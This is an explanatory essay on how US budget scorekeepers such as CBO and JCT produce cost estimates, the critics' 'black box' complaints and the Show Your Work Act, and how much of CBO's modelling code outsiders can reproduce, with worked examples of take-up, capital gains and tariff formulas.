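# Open and Closed Models at Budget Scorekeepers, and What an AI Risk Scorer Could Publish

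## What does a budget scorekeeper do, and what would publishing its model mean?

A budget scorekeeper is an official body that estimates how proposed laws would affect a government's budget. Its analysts use models, which are the formulas, code and assumptions that turn data into an estimate. Critics in the United States complain that outsiders cannot see enough of those models. A body that put numbers on the catastrophic risks of AI systems would also have to decide how much to publish, and its files would contain more dangerous material. Such a body is so far mostly hypothetical.

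The best-known scorekeeper is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). Congress created it in 1974 to have an alternative to the figures from the president's budget office. Its staff of about 270, mostly economists and policy analysts, work for the committees of Congress, above all the two Budget Committees, and make no policy recommendations. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the law requires a cost estimate, or score, for nearly every bill that a full committee approves. A cost estimate is a projection of how a bill would change spending, revenue and the deficit, usually over ten years. CBO published 779 of them in 2025 (CBO, 2026). That year its analysts also answered thousands of requests for technical assistance, some of them confidential, from congressional staff trying out ideas before a bill is public.

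The staff of a separate office, the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), estimate the revenue effects of tax bills, and the law requires CBO to use their figures. The committee has members from both chambers, and its staff numbers nearly 70, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scorekeeper Set to Play Pivotal Role in 2025 Tax Cliff Talks* (2024). JCT staff, in turn, start from CBO's projection of federal revenue. The score of a large bill therefore often combines work from both offices. For the 2022 reconciliation bill, JCT staff estimated the clean energy tax credits and CBO estimated the clean energy grants. Anyone who wanted to retrace the whole figure would need models from both offices.

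CBO reserves the word "scorekeeper" for the Budget Committees, which enforce the budget rules, and describes its own estimates as advisory. Most writers, however, use the word for CBO and the JCT staff.

Every score is a difference from a baseline, the projection of the budget under current law. In CBO's February 2026 baseline, federal debt held by the public rises from 99 percent of GDP in 2025 to 120 percent in 2036, and the yearly deficit rises from $1.8 trillion to $3.1 trillion, according to *CBO Releases February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a fiscal policy group. An earlier edition of CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* says that such projections are "not predictions". Congress will change the law many times before 2036, but CBO does not try to guess how, because the baseline is meant to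 be a fixed point for measuring bills.

The choice of baseline can affect a bill's estimated cost more than anything in the bill. Suppose a tax cut expires next year and a bill would extend it. The extension costs money if the baseline is current law, under which the cut ends, but nothing if the baseline treats the cut as permanent.

### Why a score can decide a bill's fate

Both offices publish a single figure rather than a range, partly because Congress needs one number to enforce its budget rules. A member can object on the floor that a bill breaks a budget rule, and the Budget Committees use CBO's figures to judge the objection. Reconciliation, the procedure that lets some budget bills pass the Senate by a simple majority, cannot be used for measures that raise the deficit in later years unless other savings cover the cost.

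The other part is habit. In *Broken Budgeting*, Natasha Sarin, a Yale law professor who once worked on tax policy at the Treasury, argues that scores have kept their influence over Congress even as the formal budget rules fell away. Members often refuse to vote before they have seen a score. The estimate can also shape a bill well before the vote. Sarin cites a survey of congressional drafters by the law professors Lisa Bressman and Abbe Gluck, in which one drafter described starting from a target number and working back to "retrofit the policy to the score".

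A current example is a Senate bill to provide free hepatitis C drugs and expand testing. One of its bipartisan sponsors, Bill Cassidy, is a former liver doctor who chairs the Senate health committee. Roll Call's *Cassidy’s hepatitis C bill delayed over CBO score* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Cassidy blamed the bill's lack of progress on a "disappointing score" and said talks were under way to have CBO score it again. Two years earlier, CBO had estimated that a large expansion of treatment within Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, would save about $7 billion over a decade in avoided complications, against $4 billion of extra spending on tests and drugs. Cassidy's office told Roll Call that the new cost figure was higher than a related earlier one, but would not give it. News readers could therefore learn that the score was holding up the bill, but not what the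 score was or which assumption had produced it.

### What goes into an estimate

Kling and Williams (2026), in *How Economists Can Help Inform Economic and Budget Analysis*, describe how CBO produces an estimate for a bill. Analysts read the proposal, which is often ambiguous, and look for the main ways it would affect the federal budget. They turn the proposal into model inputs and model its effects, including changes in how people behave. Colleagues then review the result, and CBO publishes it.

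An invented example shows the parts. Suppose a bill offers a single payment of $500 to anyone who meets certain conditions and applies. Two million people are eligible. The analysts expect 60 percent of them to apply, a share known as take-up. Current law has no such payment, so the baseline is zero and the score is the whole cost:

2,000,000 × 0.60 × $500 = $600 million

At 80 percent take-up the cost would be $800 million.

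The count of 2 million is data, the multiplication is the formula, and the code is whatever carries out the formula, here one spreadsheet cell. The 60 percent take-up rate is a judgement, and it is the part worth arguing about in this example because each percentage point moves the score by $10 million. Two analysts with the same data, the same formula and error-free code can differ by $200 million because they disagree about how many people will apply.

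Real estimates can be almost this simple. CBO (2025) reports that analysts reviewing a 2023 railway safety bill expected about 80 hazardous spills a year at an average of roughly $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. For a 2020 bill that gave members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit, analysts had limited information and settled on 75 percent participation.

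The four parts are harder to separate in practice. For instance, a count of eligible people may rest on judgement. When Congress extended benefits to more veterans who had served in the seas near Vietnam, the Defense Department could supply the number who had served there, but CBO had to estimate how many were still alive, how many had an illness the law links to the herbicide Agent Orange, and how many already received a payment.

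Analysts can also make judgements before they write any formula. A 2019 bill would have clarified that the Indian Health Service must treat Native Americans held in certain jails. The service read the text as a possible duty to provide much more care. CBO's analysts thought it cleared up a confusion that affected few people, and they estimated no significant cost. Their estimate would have been higher if they had shared the service's reading, but inspecting a spreadsheet would not have revealed this disagreement.

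Larger programmes require more of these choices. Sarin's example is the Biden administration's plan for universal preschool. To cost the plan, scorekeepers had to decide which states would join, what share of parents would enrol their children, and whether to count the extra work that parents might then do. CBO estimated the cost at $109 billion over ten years.

### Levels of openness

"Publish the model" can mean several things. The table sets them out for the $500 payment.

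| What the scorekeeper publishes | In the example | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| The number alone | $600 million | Whether the figure looks plausible beside similar programmes |
| A written explanation | 2 million people eligible; about 60 percent likely to apply, judging by similar payments | The arithmetic, and whether 60 percent is reasonable |
| Full documentation | Every formula, the survey behind the 2 million and each correction to it, the studies behind the 60 percent | Each step of the reasoning, well enough to build a copy of the model |
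| Code | The program that the analysts ran | Whether the program matches the documentation, and how it behaves on other inputs |
| Code with data | The program and the survey file | Whether the program and the file really yield $600 million |

Even if a scorekeeper publishes only the final number, readers can work out the assumption behind a model this small. The bill specifies $500 per recipient, so an estimate of $600 million means 1.2 million recipients. Anyone who knows that 2 million people are eligible can then calculate the assumed 60 percent share. This doesn't work when a model has hundreds of inputs and one headline result.

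CBO's published estimates normally come with at least a written explanation, because the law requires the agency to describe the basis of each one. The dispute is about whether CBO should disclose more than that. It already posts code for some of its analyses, and a CBO staff rule (2023) calls for a review before the code is posted to test whether the results replicate.

Publishing code alongside good documentation mainly helps readers find mistakes. Suppose the 2 million eligible people live in 1.25 million households, and a programmer has counted households by accident, so the published score is $375 million. A reader who rebuilds the model from the documentation gets $600 million and knows there is a mistake, though it could be in the rebuilt copy. With the original code, the reader can find the faulty line.

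Code is much less useful for examining a judgement. One line of the program sets take-up to 0.60. A reader can usefully change it to 0.80 and see how much the cost rises, but the reasons for choosing either value are in the written explanation, if there is one. Two honest paragraphs explaining the 60 percent would help critics dispute it more than the release of all the scorekeeper's code and data without commentary.

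### Replication, re-estimates and accuracy

An outsider replicates an estimate by running the same model on the same data and getting the same result. If the $500 payment again comes to $600 million, the published figure came from the published model, without a copying error or an undisclosed final adjustment. Replication doesn't test the assumption that 60 percent of people will apply.

An independent re-estimate answers the same question with a different model. Suppose another economist uses a different survey, finds 2.2 million eligible people, expects 70 percent of them to apply, and arrives at $770 million. The economist can do this without the scorekeeper's cooperation, but needs some to explain the $170 million gap between their estimates. If the scorekeeper has published its two inputs, the economist can attribute $60 million of the gap to the head count and $110 million to take-up.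 If it has published only the total, the economist can't tell how much of the gap comes from each input.

Tax policy offers a real test of this. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for members and committees, has begun using two tax models whose code is public. One comes from the Budget Lab at Yale and the other from the Policy Simulation Library, an open-source project. For CRS's *A Comparison of Two Open-Source Tax Microsimulation Models* (2026), analysts ran both on 11 hypothetical tax changes. On some they nearly agreed. Raising the top income tax rate from 37 to 39.6 percent would bring in $459 billion over ten years on the Yale model and $465 billion on the other. On others they were far apart:

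| Tax change | Yale model | Policy Simulation Library model |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the top rate on long-term capital gains and dividends from 20 to 18 percent | $220 billion lost | $122 billion lost |
| Raise the deduction for owners of pass-through businesses from 20 to 25 percent | $199 billion lost | $67 billion lost |

Because the models are open, CRS could investigate why their estimates differed. On capital gains, it concluded that the difference came from how each team had estimated the gains of the taxpayers in its data. The models also have different defaults for behaviour. The Yale modellers assume that investors sell more when the rate falls, which recovers part of the lost revenue, while the other model assumes no response. This does not explain the gap, because giving both models the same response would widen it. For a third proposal, to remove the cap on earnings subject to Social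 Security tax, most of the gap came from the Yale modellers' judgement that employers would pass their higher tax on through lower wages and benefits, which reduces income tax receipts. The other team does not assume this.

Even here, the open code alone is not enough to replicate the figures. Both models start from a 2015 sample of tax returns that users have to obtain from the tax authority, and CRS is not permitted to share it.

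The shared sample is also a reason for caution when the two open models agree. One model's estimate of the 2026 cost of the lower tax rates on capital gains and dividends is $291 billion, and the other's is $290 billion. Both teams built on the same decade-old file, so their models could have inherited the same error from it. JCT's estimate is $252 billion. Its staff have newer, confidential returns, which is some reason to trust the closed model more on this question, but they don't prove it right. The Treasury also has access to tax returns, and its estimate for the same item is $172 billion. Some of the gap between JCT and the Treasury may come from differences in how they define the tax break.

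An estimate's accuracy depends on what the policy ends up costing. If the $500 payment becomes law and 1.6 million people claim it, the cost is $800 million. The open model's $600 million estimate would then be wrong, however many people had replicated it, and an office that had announced $800 million without explanation would have been right. One miss does not show that a method is flawed, since CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes and some results will fall far from it. A long run of misses in one direction would be stronger evidence of a flaw.

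Such a record exists for the baseline. CBO found that its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 were 6 percent too low for revenues and 2 percent too low for spending. Individual scores are harder to check. CBO does look back at them when it has the data, as it did for the main parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. But a score is the difference between two projections, and once a bill has passed, nobody can observe what the budget would have been without it. Congress may also amend the law before the ten years are up. If the hepatitis C bill never passes, nobody will find out what it would have cost, and people will only be able to examine how the analysts reached their number.

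## Why do critics call official cost estimates a black box?

Critics say they cannot examine that reasoning closely enough, and they have called CBO's work a "black box" since at least 2014, when the columnist Pascal-Emmanuel Gobry used the phrase in The Week's *Open source the CBO!*. He argued that any ten-year forecast needs questionable assumptions, so other people should be able to put different ones into the same model and see what score comes out. He did not accuse CBO's economists of bias. The only half-decent objection he could think of was that scores would lose their authority once each party could produce its own, and he called that line of thinking unworthy of a democracy. People already challenge the questionable figures that think tanks publish, but CBO's figures are much harder to challenge.

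### From a magazine column to a request for an audit

The black-box complaint became a campaign in 2017, when Republicans in Congress tried to repeal and replace the Affordable Care Act. CBO had expected the law's individual mandate, a penalty for going without health insurance, to push many people into the law's insurance marketplaces. It projected 21 million marketplace enrollees by 2016, but only 12.7 million enrolled, according to *The CBO Show Your Work Act Would Enhance Transparency in Scorekeeping* by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes. The union complains that CBO still estimated a drastic rise in the uninsured if Congress repealed the mandate.

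Marketplace enrolment could have fallen short of CBO's projection because the mandate was weak, or because more people than expected kept insurance from an employer and so were still insured. An outsider would need to see CBO's assumptions to tell which explanation is right.

Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the CBO Show Your Work Act on August 3, 2017. In *Make CBO Show Their Work*, Lee (2017) attacked the mandate projections and described CBO's model as "a secret formula even Congress can't be allowed to see". Days later, a group of organisations backed the bill in *An Open Letter to the United States Senate* (2017), arguing that CBO published too little for independent researchers to reproduce its results. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the House version. In a press release that The Ponder News (2017) reposted, he criticised CBO's delays during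 the repeal fight and argued that congressional offices could save time by vetting their own drafts with CBO's algorithms and data.

The House Budget Committee held oversight hearings on CBO in 2018, and Rep. Warren Davidson's office says he was invited during that Congress to discuss the bill, but the bill went no further. *Make CBO Show Their Work* (Lee, 2019) repeated the "black box" passage with a new example, the 2009 economic stimulus. According to Lee, CBO forecast that the country would add 8.4 million jobs by 2012 and that unemployment would fall from 9 to 6 percent, but the country added only 2.6 million jobs and unemployment was 7.8 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Lee compared a forecast for the whole economy with the actual outcome. Such a forecast can fail because the recession was deeper than expected, even if the estimate of the stimulus's own effect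 was right.

The National Taxpayers Union reports that several members suggested targeted external audits of CBO at a House Budget Committee hearing in September 2024. That month the committee also sent six bills on CBO's operations to the full House. One, which would require at least two baseline updates a year, passed the committee 32 to 0.

The 2025 reconciliation act, a package of tax and spending changes that its supporters named the One Big Beautiful Bill, revived the argument about models. The loudest dispute was over the baseline, which determined whether extending expiring tax cuts counted as a cost. That choice was public, so people could follow the dispute without seeing CBO's code. Liberty Lens' *(Un)Conventional Tax Scoring*, part of an economics newsletter's series on the scorekeepers, argues that a less familiar problem also mattered. JCT's staff build assumptions about taxpayers'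 behaviour into their ordinary revenue estimates but do not publish the values.

On November 18, 2025, the House Budget Committee questioned CBO's director, Phillip Swagel. Its chairman, Jodey Arrington of Texas, said that CBO had never had a non-financial audit in 50 years and asked why they should not arrange one that year. "I support that," Swagel answered, according to the House Budget Committee's *Top Moments* (2025). He added that the details would matter, because it is easy to find people to assess the work CBO has in common with many forecasters, but Congress would need "the right group" to assess work that follows rules peculiar to legislation.

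There is no public sign that anyone has since named an auditor or begun the audit. The dozens of plans for 2026 that the Congressional Budget Office (2026) published in April do not include an outside audit. Some members had meanwhile sought to remove Swagel as director through a House resolution of January 15, 2026, which is listed in the Congressional Record index in GovInfo's *Congressional Budget Office*.

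### What the Show Your Work Act would require

The current version of the bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), or H.R. 724. Davidson introduced it on January 24, 2025, with 32 cosponsors. It would amend the 1974 budget law to list what CBO's director must post on the agency's website.

The list begins with every "fiscal model, policy model, and data preparation routine" that CBO uses to estimate the effects of legislation. A data preparation routine is the code that cleans and combines raw files before the analysis, and a mistake there can make an estimate wrong as easily as a mistake in the model. The wording covers social and economic effects as well as costs, so CBO would also have to publish the model it uses to project how many people will lose health insurance. A second clause adds any update to a model or routine.

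The third clause, the most demanding, would require CBO to release the data, programs, models, assumptions and other details of the computations behind each cost estimate "in a manner sufficient to permit replication" by people outside the agency. The bill has no size threshold, so CBO would have to publish this material for its estimate of a railway safety bill that costs $18 million a year, and for each of the several hundred other estimates it publishes annually. A fourth clause would let CBO describe data it is not allowed to disclose instead of releasing it. These requirements would take effect six months after enactment, and the bill provides no money for the work.

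In the earlier example of the $500 payment, a reader would learn the 60 percent take-up rate under the Act but not the reasons for it, because a scorekeeper can disclose an assumption without justifying it.

The bill also places no duty on JCT, so an outsider with every CBO file still could not retrace the tax part of a score. Liberty Lens' *A Good Start* calls JCT "a black box" and recommends that Congress extend the Act to it.

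Lawmakers have introduced the bill at least seven times. The table draws on the bill's text and two legislative trackers, ProPublica's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2017) and LegiScan's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2017).

| Introduced | Chamber | Sponsor and cosponsors, all Republicans | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 3, 2017 | Senate | 23 | ProPublica |
| September 25, 2017 | House | 17 | LegiScan |
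| January 30, 2019 | Senate | 21 | ProPublica |
| February 7, 2019 | House | 15 | ProPublica |
| March 17, 2021 | Senate | 15 | ProPublica |
| March 9, 2023 | House | 25 | ProPublica |
| January 24, 2025 | House | 33 at introduction | U.S. House of Representatives |

None of the earlier versions became law. In June 2026 another tracker, Congress Docket's *CBO Show Your Work Act* (2025), showed no action on H.R. 724 since its referral to the Budget Committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

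### A hidden assumption at work: capital gains tax

A capital gain is the profit on an asset such as a block of shares, and the owner generally owes tax on it only after selling. If Congress raises the rate, some owners will put off selling, and the government will collect less than it would if sales stayed the same. Estimators have to assume how many owners will wait, and that assumption can determine whether the estimate shows any new revenue.

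A small formula shows why. Let t0 be the present tax rate and t the new one. Let B be the gains that people would realise, meaning turn into cash by selling, at the present rate. Revenue is then

t × B × exp(−e(t − t0))

The last factor shrinks the realised gains as the tax rate rises, and e controls how fast. If e is 3, each extra percentage point of tax reduces realised gains by about 3 percent.

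Suppose people realise $500 billion of gains a year, so a 20 percent tax yields $100 billion, and Congress is considering a rate of 30 percent.

| Assumed e | Gains realised at 30 percent | Revenue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody reacts) | $500 billion | $150 billion | +$50 billion |
| 3 | $370 billion | $111 billion | +$11 billion |
| 4 | $335 billion | $100.5 billion | +$0.5 billion |
| 5 | $303 billion | $91 billion | −$9 billion |

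The tax rise leaves revenue unchanged when e is a little over 4. In this formula, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 1/e. Two analysts can use the same data and code, but one who assumes e is 5 will conclude that a rate of 20 percent already maximizes revenue, while one who assumes it is 3 will put the peak at 33 percent. A senator who sees only the final figure can't tell that the analysts disagree only about e.

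JCT's staff, who make the official estimates of such proposals, have disclosed some of what an outsider would want to know. In 2012 economists from JCT and CBO published a joint working paper on how sales of assets respond to the tax rate. They estimated the lasting elasticity at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, meaning that a 10 percent increase in the tax rate (from 20 to 22 percent, say) reduces realised gains by 7 or 8 percent. If that held at a 20 percent rate, e would be between 3.5 and 4, and the tax rise in the table would bring in between $0.5 billion and $6 billion. But readers can't tell from a staff research paper which value was used in a particular score.

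JCT has disclosed less about its estimates for income taxes more broadly. The key assumption there is the elasticity of taxable income, which is the percentage change in the income people report when the share they keep of an extra dollar changes by 1 percent. JCT's documents cite studies that put it anywhere from 0.1 to 1.0, and describe a table of values by income bracket. Liberty Lens reports that JCT does not publish those values or supply them on request. If the tax rate on $1 trillion of top-bracket income rose from 37 to 39.6 percent, the government would gain about $24 billion a year with an elasticity of 0.1, but only about $10 billion with an elasticity of 1.0. JCT's values should be lower than many academic ones because its ordinary estimates leave out changes in how much people work, but outsiders can't tell how much lower without the table.

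Sarin, the law professor who wrote *Broken Budgeting*, has challenged the official view of capital gains from the left. With Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and the economists Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, she argued in *Rethinking How We Score Capital Gains Tax Reform* (2022) that scorekeepers overestimate how strongly investors respond to the tax rate. Many older studies measured what happened soon after a rate change, when owners were putting off sales. Some of those sales take place later, and the government then collects the tax. The four also argued that a larger share of gains now comes in forms that respond less to the tax rate. They roughly estimated that taxing capital gains like ordinary income could raise $1 trillion more over a decade than other estimates suggested.

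Conservative critics tend to suspect the opposite error. They have argued for decades that official estimates understate how much people change their behaviour when taxes change, which makes tax cuts look more expensive than they are. Every sponsor of the Show Your Work Act has been a Republican, but distrust of these assumptions is not confined to one party. Publishing JCT's values would let both sides argue about the same number, though it would not show which side is right.

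### Three complaints and CBO's answers

Critics use "black box" for three complaints that need different remedies. Liberty Lens makes all three, saying that the scorekeepers hide their methods, change their models without notice, and publish single figures that look more certain than they are.

The criticism that methods are hidden applies more strongly to JCT. Its main model of individual taxpayers runs in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s, and handles mechanical choices such as whether a person should itemise deductions. Staff estimate many other responses separately, such as how many people will claim a new credit, and then add a dollar adjustment. JCT's documents give examples of these adjustments but no full list. To estimate how a major tax bill would affect the whole economy, JCT combines three macroeconomic models. It chooses their weights bill by bill and publishes no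 method for doing so, which means an outsider with copies of all three models still wouldn't know the result in advance.

In *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) replies that it publishes what it can, and names restricted data and limited staff time as the obstacles to publishing more. It has since posted code for more models. It also explains some judgements that never appear in code. For example, when an administration has formally proposed a regulation but not yet adopted it, CBO typically builds 50 percent of the expected budgetary effect into the baseline. Anyone can disagree with that rule because CBO has stated it. When CBO declines to explain something, outsiders cannot use a records request to compel an answer because, as the campaign group OpenTheBooks points out, the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to CBO.

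The strongest examples of secrecy in this debate involve information such as elasticities that analysts have drawn from published research. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold tax returns, but a much weaker reason to withhold this kind of information.

Critics complain that the scorekeepers change their models unannounced and with little documentation, sometimes shortly after a politically contentious result. If a revised bill's score gets worse, its sponsor can't then tell whether the new text or the new model caused the change. CBO answers that models need frequent updates because laws and data keep changing, and that it explains the results. It compares new projections with old ones in its regular reports, and its cost estimates include notes on how they differ from estimates of similar provisions earlier in the same session of Congress.

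CBO has sometimes explained its revisions well. It first projected that the extra enforcement money Congress gave the tax authority in 2022 would bring in $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. In February 2024 it explained that it had lowered its projections of such revenue, partly because the authority had been slow to hire and train auditors. Representative Andrew Clyde, a Georgia Republican, later compared the $7.1 billion with $1.3 billion in reported collections. CBO replied that the smaller figure covered only particular initiatives and that the tax authority had not tracked the total. Readers could follow both the revision and the dispute over the outcome. Still, explaining why two results differ does not give readers a log of what changed in the model. The Act's clause on updates would come closer to providing that log, although it would not require CBO to give advance notice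 or reasons.

Critics complain that official cost estimates look more precise than they are. For example, one section of the 2025 reconciliation act ends health insurance tax credits for several groups of immigrants, and the official estimate put the saving at $69.765 billion over ten years. CBO's analysts had estimated how many people belonged to those groups, how many of them would otherwise have qualified for the credit, and how many of those would have enrolled. Multiplying three uncertain estimates can produce a number with many digits, but the digits don't make it precise. Budget rules require a dollar figure, but not that level of precision. Liberty Lens objects especially to projections of the number of uninsured people, which CBO typically rounds to the nearest 100,000.

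After the November 2025 hearing, Representative Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked why CBO does not rate its confidence as high, moderate or low, as intelligence analysts do. CBO answered that for some major projections, such as deficits, it has used its past errors to calculate ranges that should contain the outcome two times out of three. For cost estimates, it generally describes the uncertainty in words because quantifying it would substantially delay work that committees are waiting for, and because data on the likelihood of different outcomes are harder to find than data on averages. The National Taxpayers Union credits CBO for moving these descriptions from deep in the text to the front page.

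That answer is reasonable for a full probability distribution, which takes time to build, but less convincing for a rating of high, moderate or low, which an analyst could add in an afternoon. In the capital gains example, if the analysts think e lies between 3 and 5 and use the midpoint, they will report only that the tax rise brings in $0.5 billion. Readers will conclude that it makes no difference, even though the analysts' own range runs from a gain of $11 billion to a loss of $9 billion. The scorekeeper could fix this by adding one sentence about the uncertainty, without releasing any code.

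### Trust without open code

Some observers doubt that scores ever owed their authority to outsiders' ability to check them. Sarin argues that policymakers trust scorekeepers because they see them as neutral. Few people in Washington think the figures are exactly right, and the scorekeepers do not claim they are. Members of Congress want a number from someone who has not tilted it toward either party.

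The November 2025 hearing gives this view some support. Before asking for an audit, Arrington got Swagel to confirm CBO's finding that the Republican reconciliation bill would lower insurance premiums. The committee's senior Democrat, Brendan Boyle, cited CBO's work to confirm that Republican policies would raise families' costs, according to House Budget Committee Democrats' *At Budget Hearing, Boyle Slams Republican Affordability and Health Care Crisis* (2025). Neither had replicated CBO's work, and each used the agency's name to persuade people who would have discounted the same claim from a party's own staff.

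Politicians also quote scores when it suits them, and outsiders have difficulty verifying that scorekeepers are neutral. Even a fair director can oversee a model that contains a mistake. Sarin thinks the rules of scorekeeping skew the results even when the staff do not, since a ten-year window counts the cost of educating small children but ends before they start work. Congress sets those rules, and they are already public. She and her colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale have built their own models to test the official assumptions, and she says the scorekeepers' work is hard to reproduce.

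## What have scorekeepers published, and can outsiders reproduce an estimate from it?

CBO said in 2018 that it would make its work easier to reproduce. After an oversight hearing that year, members asked how the agency could be more open. CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2018) described several projects, two of which bore directly on its cost estimates. The agency was rebuilding the model that simulates how many people have health insurance, and promised to document every part of the new version and publish more detail on the key parts, including computer code. It would also create an interactive version of its model of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year in appropriation bills. CBO said this version would help researchers understand and replicate the methods behind roughly 40 percent of its formal cost estimates.

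### What became of the promises

CBO finished its new health insurance model, HISIM2, in time for its spring 2019 projections. It published a description of the model and what it called "segments of computer code". A programmer can read the segments to see how particular steps work, but can't use them to run the whole model on a bill. From 2018 to 2020, a panel of outside experts, including a health economist from the University of Minnesota and a fellow of the Brookings Institution, also commented on the model as CBO developed it.

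The agency had promised code only for key aspects of the model, so it can fairly say that it kept its promise. But outsiders still could not rerun the kind of insurance projection that Senator Lee attacked.

The discretionary model is easier to reproduce because the arithmetic is simple. When Congress gives an agency money, the agency rarely spends it all in the same year. Analysts therefore apply a set of shares to each year's funding:

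spending in a year = this year's funding × share spent at once + last year's funding × share spent one year later + ...

Suppose a bill authorises $100 million a year for three years, and the agency typically spends 60 percent of each year's money in that year, 30 percent in the next and 10 percent in the year after. Spending over five years would be $60 million, $90 million, $100 million, $40 million and $10 million. The reader doesn't need a baseline projection, because current law provides almost no discretionary funding beyond the current year, so CBO measures these bills against zero.

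CBO's website has an interactive tool for this, which the agency calls a waterfall model. According to CBO's *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing* (2026), it is a simplified version of the model behind the baseline projections of discretionary spending. The tool is useful when a bill specifies an amount. When a bill gives an agency a new duty without specifying an amount, an analyst has to estimate what the duty would cost, and spending shares don't help with that. CBO's 40 percent therefore described how often it uses the method, not how many scores an outsider could reproduce.

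The agency did better with tools for exploring scenarios. In 2018 it promised a tool to show people how changes in the economic outlook affect the budget, and it now publishes a workbook for this. It also offers a calculator for the interest on new debt.

### From four repositories to 25

Most of CBO's code is on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Each project there has a repository, which is a folder for its code, data and instructions. CBO opened its GitHub page in May 2020, having previously posted code for a few projects on its own site. More than three years later, a senior adviser at the agency, Perese (2023), in *CBO’s Use of GitHub*, could list only four repositories:

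- code for measuring the errors in CBO's past projections
- a model of the tax rates that companies face on new investment
- corrections for a household survey in which people under-report the benefits they receive
- a theoretical model of how government debt affects people's welfare

All four are useful to researchers, but none of them estimates the cost of a bill. In its staff manual, CBO encouraged managers to post code "to the extent practicable" but did not require it.

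By the summer of 2025 there were six repositories, according to Liberty Lens. When members asked about the slow pace at the November 2025 hearing, CBO Director Phillip Swagel cited the work of scoring the reconciliation bill and promised more models in 2026. That work is a reasonable explanation for the pace in 2025, but not for the pace in the previous five years.

CBO then posted ten new models between February 17 and 24, 2026. CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026), published in April, put the total at 25 repositories. The repositories and the simpler tools on CBO's website differ a great deal in what an outsider can do with them.

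| Kind of release | Examples | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Models of one policy or account | Tariffs; temporary rises in Medicare's payments to doctors; oil sales from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve; Social Security trust funds | A budget figure, before any later adjustments |
| Components of larger models | Growth in health insurance premiums; state unemployment rates; business investment | A number that CBO uses in other models |
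| Data-cleaning code | Medicare prescription records; Medicaid records | The steps for preparing a file, usually without the file |
| Research and evaluation code | Accuracy of past projections; effects of government debt | The results of a published study |
| Simplified tools | Discretionary spending; interest on new debt | A rough answer without any programming |

The model of Medicare's payments to doctors probably comes closest to scoring a bill by itself, because it estimates the cost of the temporary payment increases that Congress often passes. But it covers only one narrow policy. The April list has no complete model of Medicare, Medicaid, the individual income tax or health insurance coverage, which are the subjects of the scores that members of Congress argue over.

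The data-cleaning code is useful to researchers who have separate permission to use Medicaid records. They can now prepare the records exactly as CBO's analysts do, which removes one possible reason for getting a different answer. Everyone else can read the code but doesn't have the records to run it on.

### Following the tariff model from inputs to output

CBO's tariff model is a fair test of how far an outsider can get because its inputs aren't confidential. The Census Bureau publishes the import data, and CBO publishes its economic projections. The model also matters because CBO has used it in projections involving trillions of dollars. CBO posted the code in February 2026 and in May published slides that set out the formulas and assumptions (CBO 2026).

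A user starts with monthly imports of each product from each country, classified by ten-digit customs code. The current tariff rate for a product is the duty collected divided by the value of the imports. The user then enters a new rate for any combination of product and country, and the model estimates how buyers would respond.

CBO gives the example of a higher tariff on coffee from Brazil. Some buyers switch to coffee from Colombia or Mexico, some switch to imported tea or soda, and others replace imported drinks with American ones. For each kind of switch, the model has an elasticity of substitution, which sets how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. The long-run elasticities average 5 for switching between countries, 3.3 for switching between products in the same industry, and 2.5 for switching to domestic goods.

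A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the formulas work. Suppose Americans import $10 billion of coffee a year, of which $3 billion comes from Brazil, and pay no tariff on any of it. Congress then imposes a 20 percent tariff on Brazilian coffee. To keep the sums short, ignore tea and soda. If σ is the elasticity between countries, the price index for imported coffee becomes

P = (0.3 × 1.2^(1−σ) + 0.7)^(1/(1−σ))

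The 0.3 and 0.7 are the shares of Brazil and everywhere else. When σ is 5, P is 1.043, so imported coffee as a whole becomes about 4.3 percent dearer. CBO sets the elasticity for switching to domestic goods at half of σ, so total demand for imported coffee is multiplied by P^(−σ/2), or 0.90. Imports from Brazil, valued before the tariff, are then

$10 billion × 0.3 × (P/1.2)^σ × 0.90 = $1.34 billion

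The tariff raises 20 percent of that, or $268 million. With other elasticities the answer changes a good deal:

| Elasticity between countries | Imports from Brazil | Imports from elsewhere | Tariff revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody switches) | $3.00 billion | $7.00 billion | $600 million |
| 1.4 (CBO's average for the first year) | $2.41 billion | $7.27 billion | $483 million |
| 3 | $1.87 billion | $7.52 billion | $373 million |
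| 5 (CBO's long-run average) | $1.34 billion | $7.78 billion | $268 million |

CBO uses low elasticities at first because companies need time to find new suppliers, and raises them over ten years. The model covers one year, so analysts run it 11 times, with larger elasticities and updated import values each time, to produce a full projection. In the coffee example, if total imports did not grow, annual revenue would fall by almost half over the decade even though the tariff rate stayed the same.

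The elasticities also vary among 108 industries. The long-run value is 1.7 for tobacco, whose buyers hardly switch, and 13.3 for petroleum and coal products. CBO names the study behind the average of 5 and the four studies behind the industry differences. It also admits that the evidence is thin, since the United States had not changed its tariffs this much in decades.

A critic who thinks 5 is too high can therefore put in 3 and find that long-run revenue in the example is 39 percent higher. This is close to what Gobry asked for in his 2014 column on the black box, and much more than JCT offers for the income tax.

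### Where the chain breaks

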